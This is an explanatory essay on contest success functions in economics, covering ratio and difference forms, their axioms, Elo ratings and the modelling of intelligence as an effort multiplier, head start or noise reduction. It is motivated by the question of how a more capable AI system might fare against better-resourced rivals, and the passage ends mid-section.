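# Where intelligence enters a contest success function: effort multiplier, noise reduction, decisiveness or allocation

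## What a contest success function is and why it leaves out intelligence

A contest success function is a formula that turns the efforts of rival sides into each side's probability of winning. Economists use it to study contests, in which rivals spend money, labour or troops they cannot get back in pursuit of a prize that only one of them will have. Lawsuits, elections, lobbying, sport and war are all examples. In *Success in contests*, Levine and Mattozzi (2021) compare the function's place in contest theory to that of the production function, which turns inputs into output, in the theory of the firm.

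The formula has no term for how clever each side is. This omission hardly matters for two lobbying firms of similar competence, but it matters a good deal when someone asks how a side much smarter than its rival would fare, and in particular whether an AI system that outthinks people could beat them with a fraction of their money, hardware or soldiers. To answer such questions with a contest success function, one first has to decide where intelligence enters it. There are at least four options, and they can give very different answers.

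### The ratio form

Two firms are racing for a patent. Each pays for experiments, every experiment yields a design of random quality, and the firm with the best design wins the patent. If firm A runs 10 experiments and firm B runs 20, each of the 30 designs is equally likely to be the best, so A wins with probability 10/30, or 33%. According to *Contest Functions*, a 2012 survey of the field by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, the economists Baye and Hoppe showed in 2003 that innovation tournaments of this kind are equivalent to a standard contest. The calculation assumes that the two firms' experiments are equally good, but a cleverer firm would presumably choose better ones.

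Economists generalize the calculation by raising each side's effort to a power m:

P(A wins) = x_A^m / (x_A^m + x_B^m) = R^m / (1 + R^m)

Here x_A and x_B are the two efforts, and R is A's effort divided by B's. The function is called the "ratio form" because only the ratio of efforts matters. Many papers call it the Tullock function, after the economist Gordon Tullock. The formula is easier to handle as odds, which are R^m to one in A's favor.

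The decisiveness exponent, m, determines how reliably the side with more effort wins. At m = 0, a side with half its rival's effort has a 50% chance of winning, as it would at any level of effort, so the contest is a pure lottery. At m = 1 its chance is 33%, and each unit of effort works like one ticket in a raffle. At m = 2 its chance is 20%. As m goes to infinity, its chance approaches zero, and in the limit the highest effort always wins. Jia and colleagues identify that limit with the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and the highest bidder takes the prize. They also describe contests with a low m as noisy. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, places Frederick Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat at the same extreme as the all-pay auction, because in them the larger force, after an adjustment for fighting effectiveness, always wins.

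The exponent m also determines how much an extra unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning. Up to m = 1, each further unit adds less than the one before. Above m = 1, returns increase at first and then diminish. By Hirshleifer's formula, the turning point for m = 2 comes when a side has about 58% of its rival's effort and a 25% chance of winning.

### The difference form

Hirshleifer had two complaints about the ratio form. One was that a side which spends nothing loses everything, however little its opponent spends. Peace is then impossible in the model: if both sides spend nothing and share the prize equally, either can jump from 50% to 100% with the smallest outlay. The other complaint was about that turning point. Military experience suggested to him that the big gain comes when a force grows from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger, so increasing returns ought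 to last right up to equality. He therefore proposed a function of the difference between efforts, along an S-shaped logistic curve:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x_B − x_A)))

The slope k has a similar role to m. With k = 0.04, a side that makes no effort against an effort of 100 still has about a 2% chance of winning, and if the prize is worth 100, neither side gains by being the first to make an effort. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit near-ideal battles, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that don't lose effectiveness. He thought the difference form would fit better where the loser has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted.

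The two forms give similar results for small contests between near equals but diverge as efforts grow. The table gives the weaker side's chance of winning, with m = 1 in the ratio form and k = 1 in the difference form.

| Efforts | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 33% | 27% |
| 10 against 20 (both multiplied by ten) | 33% | 0.005% |
| 11 against 12 (ten added to both) | 48% | 27% |

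Multiplying both efforts by the same number leaves the ratio form unchanged, and adding the same amount to both leaves the difference form unchanged. *New contest success functions* (2014) calls these properties scale invariance and translation invariance, and describes a family of functions that lies between them. Not every function of a difference behaves like the logistic one. In *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016) derive a family that can also be scale invariant. "Difference form" below always means the logistic curve.

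The efforts in the middle row of the table could be ten times larger for two reasons. If both sides really spend ten times as much, the two forms make different predictions, and we could in principle use data to decide between them. If the unit has only changed from thousands of dollars to hundreds, the contest is the same, and k has to shrink from 1 to 0.1 to keep the answer at 27%. The ratio form needs no such correction.

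### Skaperdas's axioms

In 1996 the economist Stergios Skaperdas asked which general assumptions lead to which formula. Rai and Sarin (2007), in *Generalized Contest Success Functions*, restate his axioms for any number of contestants. In plain words:

- The chances of all contestants add up to one.
- More effort raises a contestant's chance.
- Given that the winner comes from some smaller group, the members of that group keep their chances in the same proportion as before.
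- Chances within such a group do not depend on the efforts of anyone outside it.
- Contestants with equal efforts have equal chances. Economists call this anonymity, since it makes names irrelevant.

Together these requirements imply that a contestant's chance of winning is its score divided by the total of all scores, where the score is an increasing function of effort and the function is the same for everybody. If the chances must also stay the same when all efforts are multiplied by a common factor, the score has to be effort to the power m, which is the ratio form. The logistic difference form follows if the chances must instead stay the same when a common amount is added to every effort.

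The result is weaker for a contest between two sides. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that the method of proof works only with three or more contestants, and that the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy has given counterexamples for two. With two contestants, the only smaller groups are single contestants, so the two axioms about groups add no constraint. The remaining conditions allow many other curves. For instance, applying the cumulative normal distribution to the logarithm of R satisfies all of them, including rescaling. A side with a tenth of its rival's effort would then win about 1% of the time, against 9% in the ratio form with m = 1. The ratio form is therefore a convenient and well-understood choice for two sides, but the axioms support it only if we expect the same rule to hold when a third party joins.

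### Equal effort, equal chances

Anonymity is the axiom that excludes intelligence. If equal efforts always give equal chances, a more intelligent contestant has no advantage over a less intelligent one who exerts the same effort. Hirshleifer wrote that he was implicitly assuming the two sides' resources to be equally effective, and that one could adjust each side's effort by an "effectiveness coefficient". He added that "this straightforward generalization will be omitted here."

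The algebra is indeed straightforward, but putting a coefficient on effort is already a substantive claim about how being better at something helps. The omission may also show up in data. In a footnote, Hirshleifer mentions curves that the military historian Trevor Dupuy drew from battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. The turning point in these curves is generally slightly away from equal forces, and Hirshleifer reads Dupuy as attributing this to the superior effectiveness of German units.

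Intelligence is arguably already part of a contest success function, because "effort" can include it. Jia and colleagues treat effort as something that each side produces from other inputs. A football team's effort depends on its coaching as well as its players, and an army's effort is its capacity on the battlefield, which it produces from labour and arms. On this view, a smarter side produces more effort from the same budget. But someone who knows only the budgets still needs to know how much effort each side gets from its money, and Jia and colleagues deliberately keep that step in the background.

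Rai and Sarin make the step explicit. They let each contestant have several kinds of investment, including talent, which is fixed for the duration of the contest. Each contestant has a technology that combines its investments into an "effective investment", and the chances of winning depend on the contestants' effective investments. In this framework, anonymity amounts to assuming that everyone has the same technology. Rai and Sarin find that assumption more suitable where an administrator sets the rules for turning investments into results than in wars, elections and sport, where each contestant brings its own technology. Wars, elections and sport are also the contests in which people usually wonder about a smarter opponent.

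Other economists have put advantages elsewhere, and there is no settled practice. Clark and Riis dropped anonymity in 1998 and gave each contestant a personal weight. Levine and Mattozzi keep the function symmetric and make effort easier for the stronger contestant. Yu explicitly lists intelligence, wealth and prior knowledge among the reasons two equally hard-working students may get different scores, and allows for these differences as head starts, which count before anyone makes an effort.

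### The problem of scale

Even if intelligence should go into the formula, it is not obvious what number to use for it. Money, troops and computing power have a natural zero, so it makes sense to speak of twice as much of them. The psychologist S. S. Stevens called such measures ratio scales. On an interval scale, equal gaps mean equal differences but the zero is a convention, as with temperature in Celsius. An ordinal scale gives only a ranking. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, placed intelligence tests among ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and remarked that nobody needs to define what zero intelligence would mean. That is true for a psychologist comparing schoolchildren, but the lack of a defined zero is a serious obstacle for the ratio form, because a ratio of two test scores depends on where the zero is.

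A current measure of AI capability shows how large the effect can be. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, and its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports a scale chosen so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, scores 150. With these scores, the ratio form with m = 1 gives GPT-5 a 54% chance of winning. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the models unchanged and the index equally valid, but it would raise GPT-5's chance to 63%. Subtracting 129 would raise it to 95%.

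That trick doesn't affect the difference form, since the gap stays at 20 points throughout, but somebody must choose the slope. With k = 0.01 per point, a lead of 20 gives a 55% chance of winning, and with k = 0.1 it gives 88%. Epoch AI warns that absolute values on the index mean nothing by themselves and that other quantities need not rise in proportion to it. At the index's launch, for example, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" calculated by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. By that conversion, a lead of 20 points is a sixteenfold advantage, which gives a 94% chance in the ratio form. The time horizon does have a meaningful zero, but nobody has shown that it is the right quantity for a contest.

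Every model of a smarter contestant therefore needs a rule that converts some measure of intelligence into a quantity the function can take. Modellers often apply this rule without discussing it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models rivalry between countries over superintelligence, puts the leading country's relative capability advantage directly into a logistic function. A separate parameter for technological uncertainty determines how much a given advantage matters.

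### Elo ratings as a ratio form

Chess offers a way around part of this problem, because it measures skill by winning. The starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each player a strength s, and gives player i a chance of s_i / (s_i + s_j) against player j. This is the ratio form with m = 1 and strength in the place of effort. Chess ratings, as Edwards (2025) explains in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, are usually a transformation of those strengths:

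rating = constant + 400 × log10(strength)

An Elo rating is thus the logarithm of a ratio-form strength. Subtract one rating from another and the constant disappears; what remains is 400 times the logarithm of the strength ratio. A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength and odds of ten to one, a lead of 800 points means odds of a hundred to one, and so on. The same arithmetic now serves to rate AI systems. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks AI models through head-to-head games between the things they design, uses the 400-point scale and centres its ratings on 1000, since the results alone fix only the gaps. (Arpad Elo himself assumed normally distributed performances in the 1950s. Modern versions mostly follow Bradley and Terry, according to *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023).)

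The same win rates follow the logistic difference form when written in ratings and the ratio form when written in strengths. Suppes and Zinnes conclude in *Basic Measurement Theory* that there is no intrinsic reason to prefer either, so the choice is a matter of computational convenience. The dispute between Hirshleifer's two forms remains, because it concerns effort, which people can measure in dollars or soldiers before a fight, whereas Bradley–Terry strength is defined only by the results.

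Suppes and Zinnes show that one can raise all strengths to some power, put the inverse power into the formula, and fit exactly the same results. We therefore cannot separate the decisiveness exponent m from skill using only win rates between players with equal resources. We can if resources vary independently of skill. If strength grows as resources to the power m, a tenfold increase in resources is worth 400 × m rating points. Ordinary chess ratings don't measure this effect, because both players start with the same pieces.

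### Side A, side B and four places for intelligence

A single example makes the candidates comparable. Side A is always the more intelligent side. It faces side B with a tenth of B's resources, with equal resources, or with ten times as much, so R is 1/10, 1 or 10. Before intelligence enters, the ratio form gives A these chances:

| Resource ratio R | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m → infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
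| 1/10 | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% | 100% |

The column for m = 1 is the baseline. The example doesn't allow for draws or give an entrenched defender a built-in advantage, though economists have developed functions that do.

Intelligence could multiply A's effort, so that each unit of A's resources counts as several units of B's. It could reduce A's noise, the random variation in A's performance, so that A blunders less often while its resources still determine its average performance. It could raise the decisiveness exponent m, which makes the side with more resources more likely to win. Or it could leave the formula unchanged and improve A's allocation, so that A puts the same total resources where they do the most good in a contest made up of several battles or markets.

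## Intelligence as a multiplier on effort

The most direct way to put intelligence into the ratio form is to multiply A's resources by a number, a, before comparing them with B's. With a = 3, each of A's dollars, soldiers or working hours counts as three of B's. A's chance of winning becomes:

P(A wins) = (aR)^m / (1 + (aR)^m)

Hirshleifer's "effectiveness coefficient" would do the same job, and military analysts often express the superiority of one army's troops in this way. The odds are (aR)^m to one, so a and R only ever appear as a product. A side that is ten times as effective is in exactly the position of a side with ten times the resources. With m = 1, the running example gives A these chances:

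| Effort multiplier a | R = 1/10 | R = 1 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

Intelligence and resources trade off at the same rate at every scale here, so B can offset any finite multiplier by committing more resources. A side with no resources has no chance however intelligent it is, since any multiple of zero is zero. The multiplier adds 400 × m × log10(a) points to A's Elo rating, whatever the size of the conflict.

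The break-even multiplier, which gives A an even chance, is 1/R, so with a tenth of B's resources A needs a = 10. The decisiveness exponent m does not affect this figure, because at aR = 1 the two sides are equally strong and have equal chances under any exponent. The exponent matters a great deal if A wants better than even odds. For a 90% chance, A needs odds of nine to one, so a has to be 10 × 9^(1/m). The table shows the multiplier A needs at R = 1/10.

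| Chance of winning | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 810 | 90 | 30 |
| 99% | 98,010 | 990 | 99.5 |

At m = 0.5, luck matters so much that a side at eight times the break-even level wins only 74% of the time. An estimate of how much smarter A must be "to win" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the exponent and the desired chance of winning.

### Multipliers and weights

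Economists usually put the number outside the exponent, as a weight w on A's side:

P(A wins) = w·R^m / (1 + w·R^m)

Clark and Riis (1998), in *Contest success functions*, dropped Skaperdas's anonymity axiom and kept the others. From these they derived a version in which each contestant's score is a personal weight times effort to the power m.

Contestants can have different weights but must share the same exponent. If A had an exponent of 2 and B an exponent of 1, doubling both efforts would quadruple A's score but only double B's. The odds would then change, which would violate the axiom about rescaling efforts. Under these axioms, a personal advantage can therefore enter only through the weight. Like Skaperdas's theorem, this one needs at least three contestants.

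A multiplier of a is the same as a weight of a^m, so the two agree only at m = 1. "Ten times as effective" can mean either, and at R = 1/10 the difference is large:

| Exponent m | A's chance with a multiplier of 10 | A's chance with a weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 76% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% |

A parameter's name doesn't reliably show where it enters the contest success function. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, call their weights "effectiveness parameters", although the weights are outside the exponent.

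Patent races show the difference between a multiplier and a weight. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, model a race in which the first firm to make a discovery takes the prize. As Jia and colleagues summarize the result, the ratio form describes such a race if each firm's rate of discovery grows as its spending to the power m, with m no higher than 1, and if delay barely reduces the prize's value. If m = 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work, a hundred researchers make discoveries only ten times as fast as one. If each of A's researchers is equivalent to ten ordinary ones, including in how much work they duplicate, A has a multiplier of 10 and makes discoveries about 3.2 times as fast as a rival with the same headcount. If instead everything in A's laboratory happens ten times as fast, A has a weight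 of 10, and an ordinary rival would need a hundred times the staff to keep up.

### Cheaper effort

A multiplier can also represent a lower cost of effort. Suppose effort has a constant price per unit, and A pays a tenth of what B pays because A needs a tenth of the hours to produce the same analysis. Each dollar then buys A ten times as much effort as it buys B. If R is measured in money, the formula above applies with a = 10. Levine and Mattozzi's approach is equivalent in this case.

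The equivalence depends on a constant cost per unit of effort. If cost rises with the square of effort, a tenfold reduction in cost allows only √10, or about 3.2, times as much effort for the same total cost. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) includes both kinds of advantage in one model of a race, and its formulas correspond to costs that rise this way. In that model, a tenfold advantage in weight multiplies a racer's odds by 10, while a tenfold advantage in cost multiplies them by about 3.2.

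How a model represents strength also affects which contestant appears to work harder. *Player strength and effort in contests* (Giebe and Gürtler, 2024) reports that the stronger contestant always exerts more effort in models where strength means a lower cost of effort or a higher valuation of the prize. When strength instead means better output for the same effort, the paper finds that either side may exert more. With three or more contestants, the stronger ones work harder if only the best performer wins a prize, and less hard if everyone except the worst performer wins one.

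### When both sides choose their spending

So far we have taken R as given, but contest theorists more often let each side choose how much to spend on winning the prize. If A and B value the prize equally, they end up spending the same amount, however unequal their abilities.

If A spends 1% more, its odds of winning rise by about m percent, and if B spends 1% more, A's odds fall by about m percent. Either way the chance of winning moves by the same amount, so the extra 1% is worth the same to both sides. But it costs more to the side that is spending more, so both can be content with their spending only if they spend the same. R is then 1, and A's odds of winning are a^m to one.

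According to Häfner and Nöldeke, each side spends m times A's chance of winning, times B's chance, times the value of the prize. When the sides are equal and m = 1, each spends 25% of the prize's value, so together they spend half of it. With a = 10 and m still 1, A wins 91% of the time and each side spends about 8% of the prize's value. A's expected gain is then 83% of that value, and B's is less than 1%. These percentages don't depend on the size of the prize.

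If we describe A's advantage as a lower cost per unit of effort, A exerts ten times as much effort as B in this example, but both still spend the same amount. Whether the smarter side "works harder" in a two-player contest therefore depends partly on how we measure effort.

The result holds only up to a limit on m, which is 2 when the two sides are equal, about 1.4 at a = 2 and about 1.08 at a = 10. Above the limit, B would lose money by matching A's spending and would rather stay out. But A would then cut its spending to almost nothing and B would want to come back in, so no pair of fixed budgets is stable.

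The theory predicts that both sides put in less effort as the gap in ability widens. In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, Brox and Goller (2024) studied 4,776 professional darts matches and found that weaker players performed worse as the gap widened, but stronger players performed slightly better.

We also need to explain why side A has only a tenth of B's resources. A may be unable to raise more money, or the prize may matter more to B. By the same argument about percentages, if the prize is worth ten times as much to B as to A, B spends ten times as much. A defender whose survival is at stake may therefore outspend a smarter attacker for whom the war is one project among several.

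### Counting tries

The best-known reason to expect a multiplier comes from innovation tournaments like the patent example. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1996) measures a firm's effort by its number of independent tries, z. If F(x) is the chance that a single try falls below quality x, the best of z tries falls below x with probability F(x)^z. A's chance of winning is then its share of all the tries, z_A / (z_A + z_B), whatever the shape of F.

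The same algebra applies if firm A's researchers are smarter. Suppose each of their tries produces an idea drawn from the distribution F^*a*. With *a* = 10, each idea is as good as the best of ten ordinary ones, and the median idea beats 93% of ordinary ideas. The best of n such tries follows F^(*a*n), so A's chance of winning is *a*·n_A / (*a*·n_A + n_B). One smart researcher is therefore equivalent to exactly *a* ordinary ones, in every contest and against any number of rivals. Arguments that count AI systems as a number of copies or workers rely on a conversion rate of this kind.

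Fullerton and McAfee also let firms pay different amounts per try and choose how many tries to make. If A's tries cost a tenth as much as anybody else's, their formula gives A a 91% chance of winning against one ordinary rival, 90.5% against two and 90.1% against ten. The chance never falls below 90%, however many rivals there are, because ordinary firms stop adding tries once another would not pay for itself. Beyond that point, additional firms mostly divide the existing research among themselves. If each ordinary rival instead had a fixed budget equal to A's, ten of them would bring A down to an even chance. The effect of a multiplier therefore depends heavily on whether the rivals' money is already committed or has to earn a return.

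The derivation requires each firm to fix its number of tries in advance. In *Search Contests*, Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) instead let contestants try one idea at a time and stop when they are satisfied. Suppose two equally able contestants have no limit on tries, and each try costs 1% of the prize. Each then holds out for an idea in the top 2%, which takes 50 tries on average, so together they spend an average of the full value of the prize. One may stop after 10 tries and the other after 100, but they have equal chances of winning because both final ideas are drawn from the same top 2%. The number of tries therefore doesn't affect who wins, which removes the link between effort and success that the multiplier relies on.

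### Ideas that more people cannot reach

The assumption that a smart researcher's ideas follow F^a is also quite restrictive. It implies that A's researcher has outstanding ideas at most a times as often as an ordinary one, however high the bar is set. It also implies that A's researcher never has an idea that ordinary researchers could not eventually have had.

Suppose instead that A sometimes reaches ideas above B's ceiling, meaning ideas better than anything B's people can produce. Let q be the chance that a single try by A does so. A wins whenever at least one of its n tries succeeds in this way, so its chance of winning is at least:

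1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 5% and n = 20, that is 64%. The number of people B employs does not appear in the formula, because all of B's ideas fall below the ceiling, however many there are. Under any finite multiplier, B can push A's chance towards zero by hiring more people, so no such multiplier can reproduce the 64% floor. Even with a = 1,000, A would win only 0.2% of the time with 20 tries against 10 million ordinary ones.

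A constant multiplier can fail even if B's researchers could, in principle, have any idea that A's could. Suppose the quality of ordinary researchers' ideas follows a bell curve, and A's researchers' ideas follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. Per try, one of A's researchers is 7 times as likely as an ordinary researcher to have an idea at least two standard deviations above the ordinary average, 17 times as likely at three, and 43 times as likely at four. The number of ordinary researchers that one of A's is worth therefore depends on how good an idea has to be to win. When B hires more researchers, it raises the quality needed to win, so each round of hiring helps it less than a constant multiplier would suggest.

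*Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) studies tournaments in which the winner must beat the other contestants and also reach a minimum standard set in advance. One of its examples is the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a 142-mile race for driverless cars in which the best vehicle completed 7.32 miles. If A's ideas follow F^a, the multiplier still holds with a standard. Nobody may win, but the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's is still a·n_A to n_B. If the standard is above B's ceiling, only A can win, whatever resources B has.

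Treating one smart researcher as equal to a fixed number of ordinary ones seems a reasonable approximation for routine product improvements, where many people could find each improvement given time. It is much less plausible for a proof or design that depends on seeing several difficult things at once, because a larger group of people who each miss one of them may never find it.

### Head starts

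Intelligence might also give A a head start, which adds something to its effort instead of multiplying it. A may already have worked out a plan, for example, or know the terrain. With m = 1 and a head start b for A alone, measured in units of effort:

P(A wins) = (b + x_A) / (b + x_A + x_B)

Yu provides axioms for a general version, in which each contestant's score is a head start plus a weight times effort to the power m. The central axiom concerns how much each side's effort hurts the other. When A goes from no effort to its actual effort, B's chance falls by some percentage, and B's effort lowers A's chance in the same way. The ratio of these two percentages must stay the same when all efforts grow by a common factor. This is weaker than Clark and Riis's requirement that the chances themselves stay the same, and it allows head starts. Adding the assumption that a contestant who makes no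 effort might as well be absent rules them out. The choice between a multiplier and a head start therefore depends on whether intelligence helps a side that makes no effort.

Suppose A has a head start of 9 and, as before, a tenth of B's resources. The advantage fades as the efforts grow:

| A's effort | B's effort | A's chance with a head start of 9 | A's chance with a multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
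| 0.1 | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 16% | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 50% |

In the last row, A is almost back to the 9% it would have with no advantage. This fading comes from the ratio form. In the logistic difference form, a weight of w on A's side is equivalent to a head start of ln(w)/k units of effort. With the slope of 0.04 used earlier, a weight of 10 equals a head start of about 58 units, and it keeps its full value however much effort both sides put in.

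If the two sides choose their spending, a head start may not improve A's chance of winning. For a prize worth 100 with m = 1, two equals would each spend 25. Given a head start of 9, A spends 16 and B still spends 25, so A's intelligence saves it money but leaves the chances even. For a prize worth 20, A spends nothing, B spends about 4.4, and A wins 67% of the time. For a prize worth 9 or less, B doesn't compete. A multiplier of 10 would give A a 91% chance of winning whether the prize was worth 100 or 20.

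Fullerton and McAfee find a similar pattern in a tournament where each research try produces an idea. In one version, firms can do further research after entering, and one firm enters with the best idea so far. If that idea is better than 99% of those a try could produce, ten further tries have a 90% chance of all failing to beat it. That chance falls to 37% with a hundred tries and below 1% with five hundred. Whether firms make those tries depends on the prize. When a try costs 1% of the prize, a starting idea in roughly the top 1% is enough to stop all further research. If the prize is ten times larger, the idea has to be in the top 0.1%.

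People do not always reduce their effort when they have a head start. The rules of darts give one player in each match an advantage, and Brox and Goller found that weaker players performed better when they had it, while their stronger opponents performed no worse.

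## Intelligence as fewer errors and less noise

A multiplier makes each unit of A's resources more effective. Intelligence might instead make A more reliable, so that its plans go wrong less often even though its money and troops are no more effective than B's. The effect on A's chances depends on where the randomness in a contest success function comes from. In one interpretation, both sides perform unpredictably and the better performance wins.

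### Deriving the ratio form from noisy performance

Suppose each side's output is its effort times a random shock, which is large on a good day and small on a bad one. The side with the higher output wins. Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, showed that this gives the ratio form when the shocks follow what he calls the inverse exponential distribution. The chance that a shock falls below any level z is then:

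exp(−α / z^m)

Here α determines how large the shocks typically are, and m determines how much they vary. The ratio form follows in three steps:

1. A's output is below y if its shock is below y / x_A. The chance of that is exp(−α·x_A^m / y^m).
2. Let t = 1 / y^m, so that a high output means a low t. The chance that A's t exceeds a given value is exp(−α·x_A^m·t). This is also the chance that a radioactive atom with a decay rate of α·x_A^m is still intact at time t.
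3. The side with the lower t wins, so the contest is equivalent to a race between two atoms to decay first. Each atom's chance of being first is its own decay rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Since α is the same for both sides, it cancels, leaving x_A^m / (x_A^m + x_B^m).

If A's shocks are typically a times as large as B's, A's α is a^m times B's, and the two no longer cancel. A's odds become (aR)^m to one, so a difference in the scale of the shocks acts as an effort multiplier.

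A higher exponent m means less noise. On a logarithmic scale, each side's shock has a standard deviation of about 1.28/m. At m = 1, a shock one standard deviation above average multiplies output by 3.6, while at m = 10 it adds only 14%. Jia and colleagues describe this noise as common to all contestants, because everyone's shocks have the same m. Raising m reduces the noise on both sides, but a smarter A would presumably reduce only its own.

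### Best attempts and worst mistakes

Fu and Lu (2007), in *Unifying Contests*, explain why this odd-looking distribution might describe real contests. The logarithm of Jia's shock follows a distribution that statisticians use for the best of many random draws. The ratio form therefore suits contests that reward each side's best attempt, as when judges rank weightlifters by their heaviest successful lift or an architect enters only the best of many designs.

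Fu and Lu contrast contests decided by each side's best attempt with contests decided by each side's worst mistake. They suggest top-level chess as an example of the second kind, because one terrible move can lose a game full of brilliant ones. They associate this kind with an earlier model by Hirshleifer and Riley, in which the shocks follow an ordinary exponential distribution. With two contestants, that model also gives the ratio form with m = 1, but with three the results differ. If the efforts are 10, 1 and 1, the strongest contestant wins 83% of the time when best attempts count and 87% when worst mistakes count.

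With only two sides, we therefore can't identify the kind of noise from win rates alone. The difference matters because making A more reliable has very different effects under the two kinds.

Some economists treat the random term as skill. In *Simple Equilibria in General Contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2019), output depends on effort and on a random quantity called skill, whose distribution can differ between players. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler give the example of a promotion contest in which everyone can see the candidates' education and experience but nobody knows how well each will do the job. They point out that other papers call the same variable noise. In this framework, a more intelligent player could have a higher distribution of skill, a narrower one, or both. The multiplier describes a higher distribution, so we now look at a narrower one.

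### Making only A more reliable

Jia's distribution gives no simple formula when the two sides have different amounts of noise, but the normal distribution does. If the logarithm of each side's output has normally distributed noise, with standard deviations σA and σB, then:

P(A wins) = Φ(ln R / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. We start with a standard deviation of 1.28 on each side, which matches the noise in the ratio form at m = 1. We then change only A's standard deviation and hold A's median output fixed.

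| A's noise σA | R = 1/10 | R = 1 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 (doubled) | 21% | 50% | 79% |
| 1.28 (same as B) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.64 (halved) | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 0 (removed) | 4% | 50% | 96% |

Even perfect reliability gives A only a limited benefit, because B is as erratic as before. Removing A's noise halves the variance of the gap between the two performances, so the standard deviation falls by a factor of √2. This changes A's chances as much as an effort multiplier of about R^0.41 would, where R is A's resources divided by B's. With ten times B's resources, A gains as much as from a multiplier of 2.6. With equal resources it gains nothing. If A has a tenth of B's resources, removing its noise hurts its chances as much as losing about 60% of its effort would.

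When both sides choose their own spending, the result at R = 1 means that removing A's noise can leave both worse off. Bastani and colleagues show that two players with different skill distributions can still choose the same effort, provided that they have the same costs, prize and way of turning effort and skill into output. In our example, each side initially spends 22% of the prize's value. When A's noise disappears, each spends 31%, because extra effort is now more likely to decide the outcome. Each side still wins half the time, so its expected gain drops from 28% of the prize to 19%.

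The size of the effect also depends on the shape of the noise distribution. The next table shows the effect of removing A's noise under three assumptions about that shape, again leaving A's median output unchanged. In the second and third rows, A's chances before the change come from exactly the same ratio form with m = 1.

| Kind of noise | R = 1/10: before → after | R = 10: before → after |
|---|---|---|
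| Normal | 10% → 4% | 90% → 96% |
| Best attempt counts | 9% → 0.1% | 91% → 93% |
| Worst mistake counts | 9% → 7% | 91% → 99.9% |

When best attempts decide a contest, a weaker side wins through rare spectacular successes, and it loses these if it becomes more consistent. It has fewer such successes to lose when worst mistakes decide the contest. We therefore can't tell how much a side would gain from greater consistency just from knowing that the ratio form fits the contest.

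### Why an underdog may want more noise

In all three rows, the weaker side is better off with its noise. An underdog that performs as expected loses, so it needs to perform unusually well. Ice hockey teams that are a goal behind near the end act on this principle when they replace their goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes them more likely both to score and to concede, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

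A weaker contestant can gain from taking more risk. Suppose A has a tenth of B's resources and can switch to a plan that doubles its noise but halves its median output. Its chance of winning rises from 10% to 15%. However, if the noise is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, no amount of it can raise A's chance above 50%, and a plan that lowers median output too much will leave A worse off. B should prefer routine methods to gambles, even when a gamble would raise its average output a little.

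The number of rivals matters too. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) studies tournaments among equally able players, in which everyone chooses the same effort and the luckiest wins. Suppose A faces ten such equals but has no noise. A always produces its median output, so it wins only if all ten rivals fall below the median. The chance of that is about 0.1%, compared with 9% if A were as noisy as its rivals. In a crowded field, a contestant may therefore need to take risks even if it is no weaker than any of its rivals.

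The normal model treats calculated risks the same way as blunders, which nobody chooses. Choosing a risky plan when behind is good judgement, and an intelligent side would presumably do it more skilfully. That mistakes help an underdog in the model is therefore not a reason for an intelligent underdog to play erratically.

### Errors that subtract

The normal model also assumes that A's noise raises its output above the median as often as it lowers it, but real errors usually lower output. A chess player can't improve on the best move by mistake, and an arithmetic error rarely improves the design of a bridge. When errors only do harm, removing them makes performance better on average as well as steadier.

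Even in the normal model, the result depends on whether we hold A's median or average output constant. With a standard deviation of 1.28, A's average output is 2.3 times its median, because a few very good days pull the average up. The tables above kept the median fixed, so removing A's noise cut its average output by more than half. If we keep the average fixed instead, removing A's noise raises its chance of winning in every case, to 12% at R = 1/10, 74% at R = 1 and 99% at R = 10.

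A model with a ceiling makes the one-sidedness explicit. Suppose each side's performance is the best it could possibly do minus an error, and the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones rare. If the ceilings are equal, the side with the smaller error wins:

P(A wins) = B's average error / (A's average error + B's average error)

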